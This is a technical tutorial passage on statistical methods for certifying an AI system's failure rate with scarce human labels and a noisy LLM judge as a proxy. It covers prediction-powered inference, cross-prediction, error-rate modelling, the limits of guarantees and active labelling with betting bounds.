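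### Intervals that are too narrow

In these experiments, the single-sample version usually had a smaller actual error than the cross-fit version, but its confidence intervals were unreliable. With 20 human labels and the original AlphaFold proxy, they contained the true value 87% of the time, substantially less often than intervals from the cross-fit version or from human labels alone. When the experimenters corrupted the proxy until its correlation fell to 0.48, both tuned versions produced wider intervals, but only the cross-fit intervals caught up with the coverage of human labels alone.

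One cause is the estimated variance. The usual calculation treats the weight as if someone had fixed it in advance, and with plentiful proxy labels it gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(L)-\frac{\hat C^2}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}\right).$$

This estimate is smaller than the one for human labels alone whenever $\hat C$ is not exactly zero. Even a random proxy has some chance correlation with 20 human labels, so the interval shrinks although the true variance has grown.

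The other cause is bias, which Mani and colleagues calculate as $-T/(n\,\mathrm{Var}(G))$. For a pass/fail proxy that flags fewer than half of the outputs and is positively correlated with the truth, $T$ is positive, so the estimate is too low on average, which is the dangerous direction for risk control. This happens because a sample with unusually many flagged failures produces a large weight, which lowers the estimate a lot, while a sample with unusually few produces a small weight, which raises it only a little. In the running example, where the true risk is 0.08, the bias is about $-0.0024$ with 300 labels and $-0.036$ with 20.

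### Choosing a weight without losing the guarantee

The block method can include a weight by using

$$W_i=L_i+w\left(\frac{n}{N}\sum_{j\in B_i}\tilde G_j-G_i\right).$$

The betting bound remains valid if the operator fixes $w$ in advance. If the operator learns $w$ from the same $n$ labels used to compute the bound, the $W_i$ are no longer independent and their mean is no longer exactly the risk. The bets are then unfair, so the proof no longer limits the failure probability to $\delta$. Cross-fitting removes the bias but not the dependence between the halves of the data, so the intervals still rely on a large sample.

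Fixing the weight in advance avoids the problem without using any of the human labels. The operator can base it on past experience with the judge, on a public benchmark or simply on caution. A held-out split, where the operator sets the weight with some of the human labels and certifies with the rest, also keeps the guarantee. The table compares these options at $n=300$ with unlimited proxy labels. The poor proxy is the earlier judge that was wrong on 3% of answers when the system failed on only 1%.

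| Choice of weight | Effective labels, running example | Effective labels, poor proxy | Works with a finite-sample bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the proxy | 300 | 300 | Yes |
| Full weight | 740 | 100 | Yes |
| Fixed weight of one half | 620 | 270 | Yes |
| Weight from 50 held-out labels | 450 | 200 | Yes |
| Cross-fit weight | 620 | 300 | No |

A fixed weight of one half does nearly as well as cross-fitting for both proxies. The held-out split does badly because it sets aside a sixth of the labels and still yields a very noisy weight. The split makes more sense when the operator needs held-out labels anyway. In the film-review experiment, Einbinder and colleagues used half of their labels to find promising thresholds, and they could have used the same half to set the weight.

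A smaller weight also narrows the range of $W_i$, which is $[-1, 2]$ at full weight and $[-0.5, 1.5]$ at one half. The cap on the gambler's stake then rises from $1/3$ to $1/2$. In the running example, halving the weight lowers the typical betting bound by about 0.002 despite the higher variance, but the bound is still above the 0.104 from human labels alone. The clipping method can't use a smaller weight in this way, because at one half the clipped difference takes three values and the exact binomial bound no longer applies.

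With the betting bound, the operator can reuse labels to update the weight after each one, as with proxies that learn from a stream of outputs. Each bet is fair as long as the weight for output $i$ depends only on earlier labels.

### Training the proxy with cross-prediction

The labels can do more than set a weight. An operator might use them to train a small classifier, fine-tune a judge or choose the examples in its prompt. Correcting the resulting proxy with the same labels can hide its errors, so the simple remedy is again a split. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a way to use every label for both jobs:

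1. Divide the human-labelled outputs into $K$ equal groups, typically ten.
2. For each group $k$, train a proxy $g^{(k)}$ on the labels in all the other groups.
3. Apply all $K$ proxies to the proxy-only outputs and average their guesses.
4. Correct each human-labelled output with the proxy that did not train on it.

If $I_k$ is the $k$-th group, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{N}g^{(k)}(\tilde X_j)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i\in I_k}\big(L_i-g^{(k)}(X_i)\big).$$

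It is unbiased for the same reason as the original, since each proxy is trained without its own group's labels and is therefore a fixed rule for that group. With 300 labels and ten groups, each proxy trains on 270 labels, and all 300 contribute to the correction. This takes more computation, because ten versions of a judge would each have to judge the 30,000 proxy-only answers, making 300,000 judgements in total.

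The confidence intervals are valid only in large samples, and the proof requires the training procedure to be stable. The $K$ proxies share most of their training labels, so the corrections from different groups are not independent.

Zrnic and Candès tested cross-prediction on the Amazon data with 319, 638 and 957 human labels, a target coverage of 90% and 100 random splits. Its intervals were narrower than those from human labels alone or from a single split into training and correction labels, and they varied less across the random splits. The label totals include the training labels, which the original prediction-powered experiments left out because they treated the model as given. An operator who uses 100 labels to improve a judge's prompt and 300 for the correction should likewise compare the result with what 400 human labels alone would give.

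### Recalibrating the score and reweighting the labels

An operator can keep an existing proxy and adjust its scores instead of training one from scratch. Van der Laan and van der Laan call this calibrated prediction-powered inference. They use the human-labelled sample to fit a curve that predicts the true loss from the proxy's score, then average the adjusted scores. The curve is either a straight line or an isotonic fit, which is the non-decreasing step function closest to the labels.

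For a pass/fail proxy, fitting the line is equivalent to choosing a weight. In the running example, the line maps a flag to a failure probability of 0.857 and a pass to 0.022. Only the difference between these probabilities affects the variance, and that difference is the best weight, 0.84. For other scores, van der Laan and van der Laan prove that linear calibration and PPI++ have the same leading variance in large samples. An isotonic fit can have lower variance when the proxy gives graded scores. In large samples, it has the smallest variance of any adjustment that preserves the proxy's ranking.

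The method uses all $n$ labels both to fit the curve and to correct the estimate. With either curve, the average adjusted score on the labelled sample equals the average true loss, so the correction term is exactly zero. An overfitted proxy also produces a zero correction, which hides its bias. A line or a non-decreasing curve is much less able to memorise labels, so the method is valid in large samples, but this doesn't provide the guarantee that risk control requires at $n=300$. In simulations and on real data, the calibrated estimates often beat the original prediction-powered one and were competitive with PPI++, sometimes better.

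*MEC* (Lee and Kim, 2026) changes the weights of the human-labelled outputs instead of the proxy's scores. Its method, entropy calibration, first trains proxies by cross-prediction. It then looks for the most nearly equal weights that make the proxy's weighted average on the human-labelled outputs match its average on all outputs. The estimate is the weighted average of the true losses.

As a simplified example, suppose a ready-made proxy either flags or passes each answer, and it flags 26 of the 300 checked answers instead of the expected 21. Each flagged answer then counts as 21/26 of an answer and each passed one as 279/274. If 23 of the flagged answers and 7 of the passed ones are failures, the estimated failure rate is 0.086, compared with 0.10 from the unweighted labels.

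This guarantee also holds only for large samples, but it places a weaker condition on the proxy. To reach full precision, the method requires some linear rescaling of the proxy to approach the true expected loss, whereas Lee and Kim's analysis of cross-prediction requires the proxy itself to approach it. If the method measures closeness by squared distance, its result is asymptotically the same as that of PPI++.

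Lee and Kim simulated a continuous outcome 2,000 times, with 1,000 unlabelled examples, between 100 and 500 labelled ones and a target coverage of 95%. They tried four kinds of learner:

- When the same labels trained and corrected the proxy without any splitting, the intervals often missed the true value too frequently, especially with few labels.
- Cross-prediction, which uses even a weak proxy at full weight, mostly restored the coverage, but with 100 labels and two of the four learners its intervals were wider than those from labels alone.
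- Entropy calibration kept coverage near 95% and gave narrower intervals than cross-prediction.

### Cross-validation with a finite-sample guarantee

*Reliable Wireless Indoor Localization via Cross-Validated Prediction-Powered Calibration* (Yoo, Sifaou and colleagues, 2025) combines cross-prediction with the block method. The system estimates a device's position from the strength of its Wi-Fi signal and draws a circle around the estimate. The radius is the parameter to calibrate, and a failure is a circle that doesn't contain the device. The true positions serve as the human labels, and they are hard to collect because someone has to measure them.

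For each of the $K$ groups of labels, the procedure trains a proxy on the other groups, then computes a betting bound at level $\delta/K$ from the held-out group and the proxy-only data. It uses the smallest of the $K$ bounds. As when an operator splits $\delta$ among thresholds, all $K$ bounds hold at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, so the smallest one does too. This guarantee holds at any sample size and doesn't require the groups to be independent.

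The experiment used $\alpha=\delta=0.1$, five groups, 15,650 proxy-only examples and between 50 and 500 labelled ones. With 50 labels, Yoo and colleagues report circles about 30% smaller than those computed from the labels alone, with coverage of at least 90%. They measured coverage on only 30 test points, so each point changes it by over three percentage points.

The 30% figure is doubtful as a measure of what the proved procedure can save. Fifty labels in five groups leave ten for each bound, at a level of 0.02. Even if all ten circles contain the device, the exact binomial upper bound on the failure rate is 32%. The betting bound with its usual cap on the stakes needs at least 120 labels per group, or 600 in total, to certify a limit of 10% when there are no failures and the proxy predicts none.

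Each bound uses only $n/K$ labels, which removes most of the benefit of reusing them. With 300 labels, a single split could train the proxy on 60 and leave 240 for one bound at the full $\delta$, well above the block method's minimum of 71. Five-fold cross-validation would train each proxy on 240 labels but leave only 60 for each bound, too few to certify a 10% limit even for a perfect system.

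## Modelling the judge's error rates instead

All the methods so far treat the proxy as a black box and correct only its average. An operator can instead model how the proxy errs, using two rates estimated from human labels. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of failures that the proxy flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of good outputs that it flags. In the running example, the TPR is $0.06/0.08 = 0.75$ and the FPR is $0.01/0.92 \approx 0.011$. The FPR is slightly higher than the false-alarm rate of 0.01 because its denominator includes only good outputs.

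### Translating the risk limit into a limit on flags

The earlier formula for the proxy's average loss links these rates to the risk. If $F$ is the share of outputs that the proxy flags and $R$ the true risk, then

$$F = R\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-R)\,\mathrm{FPR} = \mathrm{FPR}+(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,R .$$

As long as the proxy flags failures more often than good outputs, $F$ rises with $R$ in a straight line. The risk is therefore below $\alpha$ exactly when the flag rate is below

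$$\alpha' = \mathrm{FPR}+(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,\alpha .$$

In the running example, $\alpha' = 0.011+0.739\times 0.10 \approx 0.085$. The proxy flags 7% of answers, so the threshold is safe.

Solving the same line for $R$ gives an estimate of the risk instead of a test:

$$R = \frac{F-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}} .$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for epidemiologists, who use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to language-model judges. In the running example, the correction gives $(0.07-0.011)/0.739 = 0.08$, which is the true risk.

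### The variance-corrected threshold

The operator doesn't know the two error rates and has to estimate them from the human-labelled sample. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, built a test that allows for the resulting uncertainty. They call it noisy hypothesis testing:

1. Run the proxy on the human-labelled outputs. Estimate the TPR from the $n_1$ failures among them and the FPR from the $n_0$ good outputs.
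2. Compute $\hat\alpha'$ from these estimates.
3. Lower it by a margin to get the critical value
$$c=\hat\alpha'-z_\delta\sqrt{\frac{\hat\alpha'(1-\hat\alpha')}{N}+\frac{\alpha^2\,\widehat{\mathrm{TPR}}(1-\widehat{\mathrm{TPR}})}{n_1}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,\widehat{\mathrm{FPR}}(1-\widehat{\mathrm{FPR}})}{n_0}} ,$$
where $z_\delta$ is 1.28 for $\delta=0.10$.
4. Certify if the proxy flags a smaller share than $c$ of the proxy-only outputs.

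The weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ appear because $\alpha'$ equals $\alpha\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{FPR}$, so an error in either rate shifts $\alpha'$ in that proportion.

A typical sample of 300 answers contains 24 failures, of which the proxy flags 18, and 276 good answers, of which it flags three. The margin is 0.0136 and the critical value is 0.0712. The flag rate of 0.07 is just below the critical value, so the threshold passes. Over repeated samples, it would pass about 55% of the time under the normal approximation. With human labels alone, it would pass slightly less than half the time, and with the corrected risk estimate, about three times in four.

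About 70% of the variance under the square root comes from the TPR, which the operator has to estimate from only 24 failures. The 30,000 proxy labels contribute about 2%.

### What the guarantee means with few labels

Feng and colleagues describe their error control as a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem is weaker than the guarantees of the block and clipping methods. It states that the probability of certifying an unsafe system is at most

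$$\delta+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_0}}\right) .$$

The second term shrinks as the samples grow, but the theorem doesn't give the constant that multiplies it. If the constant were one, the running example would allow a failure probability of 37% instead of 10%. The largest part of this term depends on the number of failures in the human-labelled sample, so 300 labels with 24 failures behave like a small sample. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation may be imprecise for rare failures and very small calibration sets, and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds as a remedy.

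Like the normal approximation for the corrected estimate, this method can fail when the human-labelled sample contains no misses. At the unsafe threshold from earlier, 50 human labels contain no misses 22% of the time. The estimated TPR is then 1 and the critical value is about 0.095 or more. The flag rate of 0.09 is below this, so the threshold passes more than twice as often as $\delta$ allows.

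The paper's appendix includes a real case of false certification, from a dataset of hateful and offensive tweets. The system under test misclassified 41% of the tweets, above the 30% limit. In one sample of 25 human labels, the judge wrongly flagged 9 of the 17 tweets that the system had classified correctly. This put the estimated FPR at 53% and the limit on flags at 67%. The judge flagged 45% of the larger set, which was below that limit, so the noisy test certified the system. In another sample of 25, the judge made no errors, so the estimated FPR was zero. The noisy test correctly did not certify the system with that sample, while the test on human labels alone did.

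Exact bounds would restore the guarantee. Since $F$ is at least $R\cdot\mathrm{TPR}$, the risk is at most $F/\mathrm{TPR}$, and the operator can bound it by dividing an upper bound on $F$ by a lower bound on the TPR. With $\delta$ divided into 0.01 and 0.09 as before, the upper bound on the flag rate is 0.0735. The proxy caught 18 of 24 failures, which gives a lower bound of 0.60 on its TPR. The resulting bound on the risk is 0.123, well above both the limit and the 0.104 from human labels alone.

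### When the judge beats human labels alone

With plentiful proxy labels and a large human sample, Feng and colleagues prove that their test has more power than one on human labels alone if and only if

$$(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2>\frac{1}{R(1-R)}\left[\frac{\alpha^2\,\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{R}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{1-R}\right].$$

Dividing the left side by the right gives the factor by which the judge multiplies the human labels. In the running example the two sides are 0.546 and 0.447, so the factor is about 1.2, compared with 2.4 for direct correction.

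The factor depends on the limit as well as the judge. If the operator relaxed the limit from 0.10 to 0.12, the factor would fall to 0.94 and using the judge would do slight harm. The test multiplies the uncertainty about the TPR by $\alpha$, so this uncertainty matters more when the limit is far above the true risk. The judge is therefore less likely to help at the strict thresholds where fixed-order testing starts.

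The prevalence correction weights its errors by the estimated risk instead of the limit, which raises the factor in the running example to about 1.6. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives the break-even point for a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs. Such a judge can't beat human labels at any failure rate if its accuracy is below about 85%. A judge with 90% accuracy helps only if the failure rate is between 17% and 83%, and a failure rate of 8% requires about 94% accuracy. In the paper's tests on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, none of the seven judges was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

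### The oracle gap

Feng and colleagues also compare their test with an oracle, a version that is given the exact TPR and FPR. The oracle's only uncertainty is about the flag rate, and that uncertainty disappears as the number of proxy labels $N$ grows. When the operator has to estimate the TPR and FPR, the uncertainty in those estimates remains however large $N$ is.

The size of this gap is easiest to see in effective numbers of labels for the running example:

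| Method | Effective number of labels |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 300 |
| Noisy hypothesis test | 360 |
| Prevalence correction | 470 |
| Direct correction, full weight | 720 |
| Direct correction, best weight | 770 |
| Prevalence correction with known error rates | 18,500 |

If the judge's error rates were known, 30,000 proxy labels would be as useful as more than 15,000 human labels. No method that learns the rates from 300 human labels comes close to that.

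Direct correction does better than the prevalence correction because it uses the human labels more fully. The 24 failures among 300 answers are evidence about the risk, but the prevalence correction uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates. The prevalence correction also divides by $\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$, which magnifies every error when the judge is weak. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, in large samples, the prevalence correction always has higher variance than direct correction at full weight, unless the judge is perfect.

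In that paper's simulations, when judges were right 60% of the time on both kinds of output, the prevalence-corrected intervals were about ten times as wide as those from tuned direct correction. The paper also estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models on Chatbot Arena, using 41 to 49 human labels per comparison. Over 1,000 random splits, the prevalence-corrected intervals had average widths of 0.76 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they covered most of the possible range. The PPI++ intervals had average widths of 0.27 to 0.30 and still contained the true value about as often as intended.

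### Tests of the noisy hypothesis test

Feng and colleagues first tested the methods on synthetic data, with 100 human labels, 10,000 judged outputs, a failure-rate limit of 25% and $\delta=0.05$. They varied the true failure rate from 1% to 50% and ran 1,000 trials per setting. Every method kept false certifications within the allowed rate. This supports the normal approximation when failures are common, since a sample of 100 at the limit contains about 25 failures, but it provides little evidence about limits of 1% or 2%.

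The noisy test had more power than human labels alone only when the judge had a high TPR and a low FPR. Under the paper's condition, a judge that catches 95% of failures and flags 5% of good outputs would double the value of the human labels if the true failure rate were 15%. If the judge instead flagged 25% of good outputs, it would cut the labels' value by more than half. Prediction-powered tests never beat the oracle. They usually beat the noisy test, although some variants did not when the judge was very good.

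Three real datasets gave similar results. For the Jigsaw collection of toxic comments and a collection of hateful and offensive tweets, small language models classified the texts, and a failure was a wrong classification. For SafeRLHF, a failure was an unsafe response from the model Alpaca-7B. Larger Llama, Qwen and Mistral models acted as judges. The noisy test was considerably more powerful than a test using human labels alone when the judge was reliable, and it also did better when the classifier was weaker. Prediction-powered tests were typically more powerful than the noisy test, especially with poor judges.

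Feng and colleagues accept this loss of power to learn how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. An operator can't tell from a single correction term of 0.01 whether the judge misses many failures and raises almost as many false alarms, or rarely makes either mistake. The two error rates distinguish these cases and can help the operator choose between judges or prompts. That choice needs separate human labels, as does any other tuning of the proxy.

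### Maximum likelihood and constraints on the judge

The operator can recover the information that the prevalence correction discards by estimating $R$, TPR and FPR together. Let $n_{LG}$ be the number of human-labelled outputs with true loss $L$ and proxy loss $G$, and let $N_1$ and $N_0$ be the numbers of proxy-only outputs that the proxy flags and passes. Maximum likelihood picks the three values that maximize

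$$\begin{aligned}
&n_{11}\log(R\,\mathrm{TPR})+n_{10}\log\big(R(1-\mathrm{TPR})\big)\\
&+n_{01}\log\big((1-R)\mathrm{FPR}\big)+n_{00}\log\big((1-R)(1-\mathrm{FPR})\big)\\
&+N_1\log F+N_0\log(1-F) .
\end{aligned}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* shows that for pass/fail losses, modelling the judge's error rates gives an estimate with the same large-sample variance as direct correction at the best weight. Three numbers can describe any pattern of misses and false alarms, so the error-rate model adds no assumption that could make the estimate more precise. The operator needs additional knowledge about the judge to get a more precise estimate.

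Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, add such knowledge by restricting the TPR and FPR to intervals. They set each interval from the human labels so that it contains the rate with 75% probability under a uniform prior. On Jigsaw and SafeRLHF, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly as much as adding 10% more human labels would. A second version groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group. It reduced the error by up to about 23% on Jigsaw and 30% on SafeRLHF, and helped most when labels were scarce.

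But a lower mean squared error doesn't make certification safer. The constraints reduce variance by accepting some bias, and the method has no upper confidence bound. Its theory covers error rates that the operator fixes at single values, not intervals learned from the same labels. Shen and colleagues prove that fixing a rate at a wrong value causes a bias that never disappears, so with enough human labels the unconstrained estimate is better.

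When failures are rare, an error in the FPR changes the estimated risk far more than an equal error in the TPR. In the running example, overstating the TPR by one percentage point lowers the estimated risk from 0.080 to 0.079, but overstating the FPR by the same amount lowers it to 0.067. Good answers outnumber failures by more than eleven to one, so even a small change in the FPR changes the expected number of flags substantially.

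Bounds from outside the sample can help more, if they are correct. Feng and colleagues tried two kinds in their test: loose bounds, based only on the assumption that the judge was better than chance, and tight bounds, within 1% to 5% of its true error rates. Both made the test more powerful, particularly with fewer than 50 human labels. They warn that if the true rates fall outside the bounds, the test may certify unsafe systems too often.

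The operator needs only a lower bound on the TPR to certify a threshold. If the proxy is known to catch at least 75% of failures, the risk is at most the flag rate divided by 0.75. Based on the 30,000 proxy labels, the flag rate is below about 0.072, so the risk is below 0.096 and the threshold passes without any new human labels. But if the operator wrongly believed that the proxy catches 95% of failures, the unsafe threshold with a risk of 0.11 would get a bound of 0.097 and pass almost every time.

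### When error rates carry over to new data

If people label a random sample of the outputs that the operator wants to certify, direct correction is valid and more precise than modelling the error rates. Modelling them is more attractive when the human labels come from a different dataset. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* assumes that the failure rate may differ between the two datasets while the TPR and FPR stay the same. Under that assumption, the prevalence correction converges to the right value, but direct correction does not.

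Suppose the operator has human labels from a month when 2% of answers were failures, and the rate has since risen to 12%. With the running example's error rates, the proxy now flags about 10% of answers. In the old data, its false alarms slightly outnumbered its missed failures, so the correction term is $-0.006$ and the corrected estimate is 0.094, which looks safe. The prevalence correction gives the true rate, 0.12.

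The same property lets the operator choose how many failures to include in the labelled set. The paper's allocation rule would put about 80 failures among the 300 labels in the running example, instead of 24, and raise the effective number for the prevalence correction from 470 to about 690. This works only if the operator has a stock of known failures, since finding 80 by checking random answers would take about 1,000 labels. Looking for them among flagged answers would take fewer labels but would make the estimated TPR 1, because the proxy has flagged every failure found that way.

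It is plausible that the proxy's error rates stay stable when the same system makes the same kinds of mistakes, only more or less often, but much less plausible when the kinds of mistakes change. Suppose half of the failures are wrong calculations and half are invented sources, and the proxy catches all of the wrong calculations but only half of the invented sources. Its TPR is then 0.75. If a new model version's only failures are invented sources, the TPR falls to 0.5. At a true risk of 0.11, the proxy would flag 6.5% of answers, and the old error rates would give an estimated risk of 0.073.

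*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates on one agent can't in general be applied to another, because they can depend on the run records the judge reads. It recommends correcting for them only where the calibration data cover the target and the judge is informative. The Chatbot Arena results also suggest that error rates differ between models. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people 74% of the time when they preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash to Claude Opus 4, and 44% of the time when they preferred Qwen3-235B to Claude Opus 4. Each figure comes from fewer than 50 labels, so chance may explain part of the difference.

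The judge's error rates change less between thresholds on the same system. In the running example, the TPR falls only from 0.75 to 0.73 between the safe and unsafe thresholds, and the FPR hardly changes. Reusing the safe threshold's error rates would give an estimated risk of 0.107 at the unsafe threshold, which is closer to the true 0.11 than the 0.10 from reusing the correction term.

### What proxy labels can reveal by themselves

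Without human labels, the flag rate provides one equation for three unknowns, which are the risk and the proxy's two error rates. A flag rate of 7% fits a risk of 7% and a perfect proxy. It also fits a risk of 35% and a proxy that catches one failure in five with no false alarms, or a risk of zero and a proxy that wrongly flags 7% of answers. More proxy labels can't distinguish between these cases.

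It seems possible to estimate a judge's error rates by having it rate each output several times. If its errors are independent from one rating to the next, the pattern of agreement contains information about those rates. Statisticians have used latent-class models of this kind since Dawid and Skene's work in 1979. The simplest version has two error rates and a failure rate to estimate, so it needs at least three ratings per output. It also needs an assumption about which class is which, because swapping the labels fits the data equally well.

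*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) resolves this by assuming the judge accepts good outputs more often than bad ones, which means its two error rates add up to less than 1. Majority voting needs a stronger assumption, that each error rate is below one half. In one test, the smallest model in the paper wrongly accepted 79% of bad answers. Its two error rates added up to 0.91, so it met the weaker condition, but a majority of its votes would usually accept a bad answer.

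Independence is the harder assumption to defend. If the proxy in the running example gave an answer the same verdict each time, its three ratings would always agree. Fitting the model would then give the proxy an error rate of zero and a risk of 0.07, because a failure that the proxy always passes gets the same ratings as a good answer. Using different judges helps only as far as their errors differ. In the study described earlier, a panel of nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows that without independence, the ratings generally determine only a range for the failure rate. Validated bounds on the judge's error rates can narrow that range, but validating them requires true labels.

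Judges that compare pairs of answers have a similar problem. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied the common practice of estimating a judge's preference for long answers and subtracting it. In the usual model, the judge's choice depends on the difference in $\theta_i+c\,x_i$ between the two answers, where $\theta_i$ is the quality of answer $i$, $x_i$ indicates whether it is elaborate, and $c$ is the judge's bias. For any number $d$,

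$$\theta_i+c\,x_i=(\theta_i+d\,x_i)+(c-d)\,x_i .$$

Every comparison would therefore have the same probabilities if elaborate answers were better by $d$ and the judge were less biased towards them by the same amount. In data from 48 sets of real judgements, the likelihood was exactly flat along this line, even with 26 times as many comparisons. A supposedly debiased score therefore reflects the analyst's prior assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to length. The correction made five cheap but competent judges much better at finding the best answers where that assumption roughly held, but it removed real differences in quality from the scores where better answers tended to be longer.

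Xu and colleagues propose two remedies. The first checks whether the correction improves agreement with trusted labels on ten or more items, and applies it only if it does. The second presents the same content in a short and an elaborate version, so that length varies while quality stays fixed. This makes the bias identifiable without human labels, but only for features that the experimenter can change without affecting quality. It would not work for invented sources, for example, because adding one makes an answer worse.

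## Choosing which outputs humans check

In the running example, 93% of the labels in a random sample go to answers that the proxy passes, and nearly all of those answers are good. Some of those labels might be more useful on answers that the proxy is more likely to get wrong. A labelling policy controls where the labels go by giving each output its own probability of being sent to a human. The risk estimate then has to account for the unequal probabilities.

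### Weighting by the labelling probability

Suppose a proxy labels 100 answers, 20 of them with low confidence. Ten of those 20 are failures, and so are five of the other 80, so the true failure rate is 15%. If people checked only the 20 low-confidence answers, they would find a failure rate of 50% and learn nothing about the other 80.

Now suppose people check all the doubtful answers and each of the others with probability 0.2. On average they check 16 of the 80 and find one failure. The plain average over the 36 checked answers is 11/36, or 31%, because doubtful answers are still overrepresented. To repair this, the operator divides each loss by the probability that its output had of being checked. An answer checked with probability 0.2 then counts five times, once for itself and four times for similar answers that nobody checked. The estimate becomes

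$$\frac{10\times 1+1\times 5}{100}=0.15 .$$

*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) credits this inverse-probability weighting to Horvitz and Thompson, who published it in 1952.

With a proxy, the operator weights the corrections instead of the losses. Suppose the proxy flags 12 of the doubtful answers and passes everything else, so its average is 0.12. The corrections for the doubtful answers sum to $10-12=-2$. The proxy missed the one failure found among the other answers, and that correction of 1 counts five times. The estimate is again $0.12+(-2+5)/100=0.15$. Without the weights, the average correction would be $-1/36$ and the estimate would be 0.09, far below the true rate.

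The augmented estimator from the missing-data literature uses human labels to correct the model-predicted ones, and weights each correction by $S_i/\pi_i$. Here $S_i$ is 1 if output $i$ gets a human label and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that it gets one. For any given output, $S_i$ has mean $\pi_i$, so $S_i/\pi_i$ has mean 1 and the weighted correction has the right mean. This argument fails if $\pi_i$ is zero for some outputs, because weighting can't correct errors in a group of outputs that people never check.

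### Separate capital for each threshold

*Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) combines these weights with risk control in a setting where outputs arrive one at a time and the operator keeps updating the certified threshold. The method uses the same kind of betting game as the fixed-sample bound, but the gambler now bets against the risk limit and keeps separate capital for each candidate threshold.

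If people label everything, the capital for threshold $\lambda$ after $t$ outputs is

$$K_t(\lambda)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\nu_i(\alpha-L_i(\lambda))\big),$$

where $L_i(\lambda)$ is the loss on output $i$ at that threshold and $\nu_i$ is the stake. The capital grows if the losses average less than $\alpha$, so a large value is evidence that the threshold is safe. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose the risk at $\lambda$ is at or above the limit, so $R(\lambda)\ge\alpha$.
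2. The gambler chooses $\nu_i$ from earlier data only. Given those data, the next factor averages $1+\nu_i(\alpha-R(\lambda))$, which is at most 1.
3. The expected capital after each bet is therefore no more than the capital before it. A process with this property is a supermartingale.
4. The capital starts at 1 and the limits on the stake keep it from going negative, so Ville's inequality applies as it did to the fixed-sample bound.

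Statisticians call this kind of capital an e-process. If the hypothesis under test is true, the capital's expected value is at most 1 no matter when the operator decides to stop.

After each output, the procedure certifies the most permissive threshold for which the capital has reached $1/\delta$ at that threshold and all stricter ones. It can certify an unsafe threshold only if the capital reaches $1/\delta$ at the strictest unsafe one. The chance of this ever happening is at most $\delta$, so

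$$P\big(R(\hat\lambda_t)\le\alpha\ \text{for all}\ t\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

The operator can therefore look at the results after every label and either stop, if the threshold is useful enough, or collect more labels.

Xu and colleagues assume in their proof that the risk falls steadily as the threshold becomes stricter. This assumption can fail for systems that withhold answers. However, the argument for fixed-order testing still applies to a finite list of thresholds, because the first unsafe threshold in the list does not change over time. The gambler for each threshold would skip the answers withheld at that threshold.

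A certificate designed for one fixed sample size isn't valid if it is checked repeatedly as data accumulate. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) show in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* that if an operator kept recalibrating with such a method, the true risk would almost surely exceed the limit $\alpha$ again and again. Their alternative requires the average loss to be below $\alpha$ by a margin that shrinks like $\sqrt{\log\log n/n}$, and they prove that no margin that shrinks faster is valid at all times. With $\alpha=\delta=0.10$, their formula allows at most 12 failures among 300 labels, while the exact test for a single check allows 22. Their rule also needs a label for every calibration example.

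### Betting when people check only some outputs

To label only part of the stream, Xu and colleagues replace the loss in each factor by the proxy loss plus a weighted correction:

$$1+\nu_i\Big(\alpha-G_i-\frac{S_i}{\pi_i}(L_i-G_i)\Big).$$

If nobody checks output $i$, the gambler bets on the proxy loss alone. Because $S_i/\pi_i$ averages 1, the expected factor is the same as with full labelling, and the rest of the proof doesn't change. As before, a poor proxy reduces power but doesn't affect validity.

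The proxy and the labelling policy can use everything learned from earlier outputs, plus the current output but not its label. The operator can therefore retrain both after each label without setting any labels aside. A separate proxy isn't always necessary. For example, a classifier that returns a set of possible labels also gives each label a probability, and the total probability of the labels outside the set is an estimate of the expected loss.

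### Deriving the best labelling policy

The operator needs fewer labels when the capital grows faster. Xu and colleagues measure growth by the average logarithm of the factor and look for the proxy and policy that maximize a lower bound on this average. Let $Z=G+(S/\pi)(L-G)$, and let $B$ be the labelling budget, the average share of outputs that people can check.

1. Since $\log(1+y)\ge y-y^2$ for $y\ge-1/2$, the growth rate is at least
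$$\nu(\alpha-R)-\nu^2\big[(\alpha-R)^2+\mathrm{Var}(Z)\big]$$
for small enough stakes. The proxy and the policy affect only $\mathrm{Var}(Z)$.
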